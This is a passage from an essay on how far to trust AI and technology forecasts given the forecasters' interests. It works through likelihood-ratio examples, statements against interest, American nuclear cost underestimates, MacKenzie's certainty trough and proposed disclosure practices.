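Critics could also suggest plausible motives for what company employees say about machine consciousness, but those motives don't show who is right. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft denies that AI systems are conscious, perhaps because his company wants to sell them without owing them anything. Henry Shevlin of Google DeepMind expects researchers to take the possibility seriously, perhaps because that would make a philosopher of mind more useful to his employer.

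Krabbe and Walton conclude that a bias attack should press the speaker for better support without ending the discussion. The coal director could provide that support by citing an independent investigation. Kurzweil can provide it for the falling price of computing, since other people have collected the same data, but not yet for his forecast of robots that enter the brain through its capillaries, which depends much more on his own judgement.

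Armstrong and colleagues offer a test for whether a forecast's author is affecting a reader's judgement of the argument. The reader imagines that somebody else wrote the forecast, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber, and checks whether the argument now seems better or worse.

### What an interested forecaster's word is worth

Most readers can't check every step of a forecast, so they sometimes have to decide whose word to take. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggests that a layperson choosing between experts who disagree can look at their arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their past record.

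Interests are often among the easiest of these to find out. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the reports paid for by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those paid for by drug companies. The companies' researchers needn't have lied, because companies may mostly pay for studies of drugs they already expect to do well. But readers who don't know how a company chose its studies should still be less impressed by a favourable report if the company paid for it.

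A likelihood ratio can express how much less. Suppose you give a 30 percent chance to human-level AI arriving within five years, and then the head of an AI company predicts it. You think this person would predict it with probability 0.9 if it were coming and 0.7 if it weren't. Your new estimate should be:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.27/0.76, or about 36 percent

Suppose the same prediction comes from a source with less to gain, who would make it with probability 0.6 if human-level AI were coming and 0.2 if it weren't. Your estimate should rise to 0.18/0.32, or about 56 percent. This source would miss a real success more often than the company head would, but would also raise far fewer false alarms, so the likelihood ratio is 3 instead of about 1.3.

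The company head's prediction is still slight evidence that it will come true. A reader who becomes more doubtful because someone with a stake in success predicted it is usually wrong to do so, unless that person is more likely to predict success when it isn't coming than when it is. The same numbers could also apply to the head of a safety organisation who would warn in most circumstances that powerful AI is near.

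Agreement among company heads may add little. If three of them made the prediction independently, your estimate would rise from 30 to about 48 percent. But Goldman proves that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. A devoted follower agrees with a guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so even a thousand followers add no evidence. Company heads don't all follow one guru, but they compete for the same investors and read the same results. Funders can also make agreement less informative by giving grants mainly to people who share their views.

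Goldman thinks a forecaster's track record, where one exists, may be a layperson's best evidence. Only experts can calculate when an eclipse will happen a century from now, but anyone can see on the day whether they were right. A reader can also use a forecaster's track record to estimate the probabilities in the calculation above, by counting how often the forecaster predicted a success that happened and how often they predicted one that didn't. No one can yet do this for machine consciousness, so laypeople have to rely more on the other kinds of evidence.

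Novices can also assess the issue for themselves. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 reply to this line of work, notes that Goldman and his successors had good reasons to prefer assessing the experts, whose training gives them a large advantage. Forecasts from trends are a partial exception, because anyone with the data and a calculator can check a doubling time, even if they know nothing about chip design.

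### Statements against interest

The same arithmetic explains why people pay attention to statements that seem to go against the speaker's own interests. The company head in the example has a 10 percent chance of not predicting early success if it is coming, and a 30 percent chance if it isn't. If they say human-level AI is more than five years away, your estimate should fall from 30 percent to 12.5 percent. The same statement from the other source would lower it only to about 18 percent.

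The same reasoning applies to sceptics. Say a professional sceptic would dismiss an early date with probability 0.95 if it were wrong and 0.7 if it were right. If your estimate that the date is right starts at 30 percent, a dismissal lowers it only to 24 percent, but a concession that human-level AI is coming soon should raise it to 72 percent.

Warnings by laboratory staff can be costly in this way. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expected to lose shares that he said made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth, although OpenAI later let him keep them. His refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere, because few people would risk so much for a claim they didn't believe, but it is weaker evidence that he was right about AI.

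Warnings can also bring rewards. A former employee may gain an audience, a job at a safety organisation or the respect of worried friends, and Kokotajlo is now far better known than when he worked at OpenAI. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising its power to customers. Fortune quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman saying he gets nervous at rumours that people think they have "sufficiently solved alignment" (making AI systems act as people intend) and can continue training. The warning may be sincere, but it could also make OpenAI's rivals look careless.

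The number of people who could have given a warning also matters. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of resigning with a public warning in a given year even if the danger is small. The chance that at least one does so is about 86 percent. If the danger is large and each person's chance is five times higher, at least one such resignation is almost certain. The likelihood ratio for "somebody resigned and warned the public" is therefore only about 1.2. Ten resignations in a year would be much stronger evidence, because a small danger would produce about two on average, but only if the ten people decided independently, which colleagues seldom do.

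The content of a warning can matter more than the number of people who give it. If a departing researcher describes a test that others can repeat, readers no longer need to guess at the researcher's motives.

### Nuclear cost forecasts

People who wanted a particular answer have long made forecasts about American nuclear power. Farmer and Lafond cite the threefold underestimates of its cost as an example of how expert forecasts can go wrong. They list vested interests as one possible reason, along with copying other experts and relying on the same information.

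The example comes from Cooper (2009), *The Economics of Nuclear Reactors*, which collected the costs of 100 American reactors built between 1971 and 1996. In the 1960s and 1970s, reactor sellers produced low cost estimates and government officials repeated them. Electricity companies ordered more than 200 reactors in about a decade but later cancelled half of them. The last group they completed cost on average seven times as much as the sellers had projected for the first reactor of the boom.

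Between 2001 and 2004, reactor sellers and academics published a new round of cost estimates. These were about a third of what one would have expected from the reactors completed in the 1990s. Electricity companies later gave some figures that were twice as high, and analysts on Wall Street and elsewhere gave even higher ones. Forecasters further removed from the sellers therefore tended to give higher estimates.

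Cooper was arguing against new reactors, so the same caution applies to him. But later events support the analysts who expected high costs. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, finished in 2023 and 2024, cost about $35 billion, up from an original estimate of about $14 billion.

Low forecasts can also be honest mistakes. The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986) found that inflation-adjusted costs rose from about $700 per kilowatt for reactors begun in 1966–67 to about $3,100 for those begun in 1974–75. About three-quarters of the increase came from builders using more land, labour, materials and equipment. A forecaster in 1967 could easily have failed to foresee that.

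Honest forecasters should learn from such mistakes, though, so their later errors should be smaller or include overestimates as well as underestimates. That didn't happen with American nuclear plants. Those begun after 1970 exceeded their estimated construction costs by an average of 241 percent. The Energy Information Administration also found that reactors that took longer to build required more labour and materials, but the electricity companies' estimates showed no such relationship.

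An AI company that wants investment has a motive to forecast early success, just as a reactor seller has a motive to forecast low costs. Yet the leaders of AI companies have recently been closer to the truth about AI's capabilities than most other groups. Someone who rejected every forecast from an interested party would have done well on nuclear power and badly on AI. Knowing a forecaster's interest helps a reader guess the direction of an error, but the reader needs a record of results to measure its size.

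### The certainty trough

People who work closest to a technology can be less confident about it than people who rely on their work. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described this pattern in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance. The engineers and scientists who produced the measurements knew the weaknesses in the data and had some doubts about the missiles' accuracy. People who were committed to the missiles but relied on other people's measurements had the fewest doubts. Outsiders who opposed the missiles or favoured a rival weapon had the most. A chart of uncertainty against distance from the work therefore dips in the middle, which MacKenzie called the certainty trough.

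In AI, the people in the trough would be investors, executives and enthusiasts who support the technology without running the tests. Researchers who run the tests often sound less sure. METR, for example, published a warning about its own longest time horizons.

MacKenzie's chart is a rough sketch, and it doesn't fit every field. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen found in 2005 that some climate modellers were less aware of their models' weaknesses than scientists who worked at some distance from the models. People who have spent years building something can become attached to it. The trough is therefore a good reason to ask the people who did the measuring what might be wrong, though their answer may be incomplete.

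### Do experts give different dates?

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala tested whether expertise makes a visible difference to forecasts of human-level AI. They used 257 AI predictions made between 1950 and 2012, of which 95 gave dates. Excluding dates after 2100, Armstrong and colleagues report a standard deviation of 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 years for non-experts'.

This comparison couldn't show who was right, because human-level AI hadn't arrived. But it does set a limit on how accurate the experts could be as a group. The average squared error of a set of predictions is:

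variance of the predictions + (average prediction − true date)²

The second term can't be negative, so the experts' typical error (the square root of this average) will be at least 26 years whatever the true date turns out to be. Part of the spread exists because the predictions span six decades, but expertise clearly didn't lead to agreement.

Mizrahi argues more generally, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, that experts have much the same biases as other people and judge little better under uncertainty. That seems too sweeping, since how well experts do depends on the kind of judgement. Armstrong and colleagues cite research in which experts did well at repeated tasks with quick feedback and badly at unique tasks without it. Someone who forecasts benchmark scores every year gets such feedback, but nobody has had any on forecasts for 2045.

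Armstrong and Sotala also tested the suspicion that people forecast AI just in time to save themselves from death, which Kevin Kelly named the Maes–Garreau law in 2007. They found no evidence for it. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948 and has often said he hopes to live indefinitely, would be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045. His critics may be right that hope influenced his dates, but they can't cite a general tendency among forecasters as support.

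A much clearer pattern was that more than a third of the predictions placed AI 15 to 25 years in the future, whether or not they came from experts. The predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern. A date in that range is close enough to interest an audience but won't be tested soon. Kurzweil's forecasts don't fit this pattern, because he first placed human-level AI 30 years ahead and the Singularity 40 years ahead, and he has kept both dates as they came closer.

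### Forecasts that help themselves come true

Moore's law is the best-known technology forecast that people turned into a plan. A new generation of chips needs finer printing machines, purer materials and new design software. Different companies supply these, and each product is of little use until the others are ready. In the 1990s, the American semiconductor industry began to publish roadmaps listing what suppliers would have to deliver, and when, for transistor counts to keep doubling on schedule. A supplier could expect customers to be ready if it delivered on time, and Gordon Moore observed that a chip maker could expect to fall behind its rivals if it was late. Each company had a reason to keep to the forecast because it expected the others to do so.

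A target helps when the main obstacle is getting many companies to invest at the same time, but the roadmaps couldn't overcome physical limits such as the heat that stalled clock speeds. The 2001 edition projected speeds above 25 gigahertz by 2016, but desktop processors typically ran at about 4 gigahertz that year.

AI forecasts can affect investment in the same way. If company heads persuade investors that human-level AI is near, the investors pay for more computing, which makes human-level AI more likely to arrive early. This influence is a good reason to listen to a company head's forecast of how much computing the company will buy next year, but a much weaker reason to believe the same person's forecast of the economy in 2045, which depends on what millions of other people do.

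Armstrong and colleagues similarly distinguish goals that people can reach through hard work and resources, which they call grind, from goals that need new insight. They consider Moore's law perhaps the ultimate example of grind and use the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, as an example of insight. But people proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of AI in November 2026, so spending on computing can now produce some kinds of insight too. The power to direct that spending therefore matters for more forecasts than in 2014.

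Warnings can prevent what they forecast. If a safety organisation predicts a disaster by 2030 and governments then avert it, the prediction will look like a mistake. But the organisation could also claim credit for any year without a disaster, even if there was never any danger. To avoid both problems, it should say in advance how likely the disaster is with and without particular laws. Company heads should likewise say how far their predicted dates would move if investment stopped growing.

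### When to look at the forecaster

A forecaster's position should matter most when they offer neither an argument others can check nor a record of similar forecasts. If the head of a company says human-level AI is two years away because of systems the public hasn't seen, outsiders have only that person's word for it. The company head may know more than they do, so they shouldn't ignore the claim, but they should ask how often company heads make similar claims that don't come true.

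The forecaster's position should matter least when anyone can check the data and the reasoning. Any financial interest Kurzweil had in chips, for example, would not change what computing cost in 1939. Many forecasts can be only partly checked in this way, including the models behind AI 2027, where the data are public but the forecasters chose some important numbers by judgement. Readers should consider the forecasters' position when assessing those choices, but not when checking the arithmetic.

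If an expert expects human-level AI by 2029 because of METR's chart, and you have already taken the chart into account, the expert's opinion adds only what they know or understand beyond it.

A few disclosures would make it easier to judge how much a forecaster's position should count. Forecasters should state any pay, shares or grants that depend on people believing the forecast, and sceptics should include what they earn from books and newsletters. They should also say when they first made the forecast, because a view someone held before taking a job can't be a result of it. Organisations should name their main funders and the AI companies those funders have invested in. Someone who relies on private information could at least say what kind it is, such as a test result or a spending plan, and whether an outside evaluator has seen it. Companies should publish any agreements that stop current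 or former staff from criticising them, because a lack of criticism from staff bound by such agreements is poor evidence of safety.
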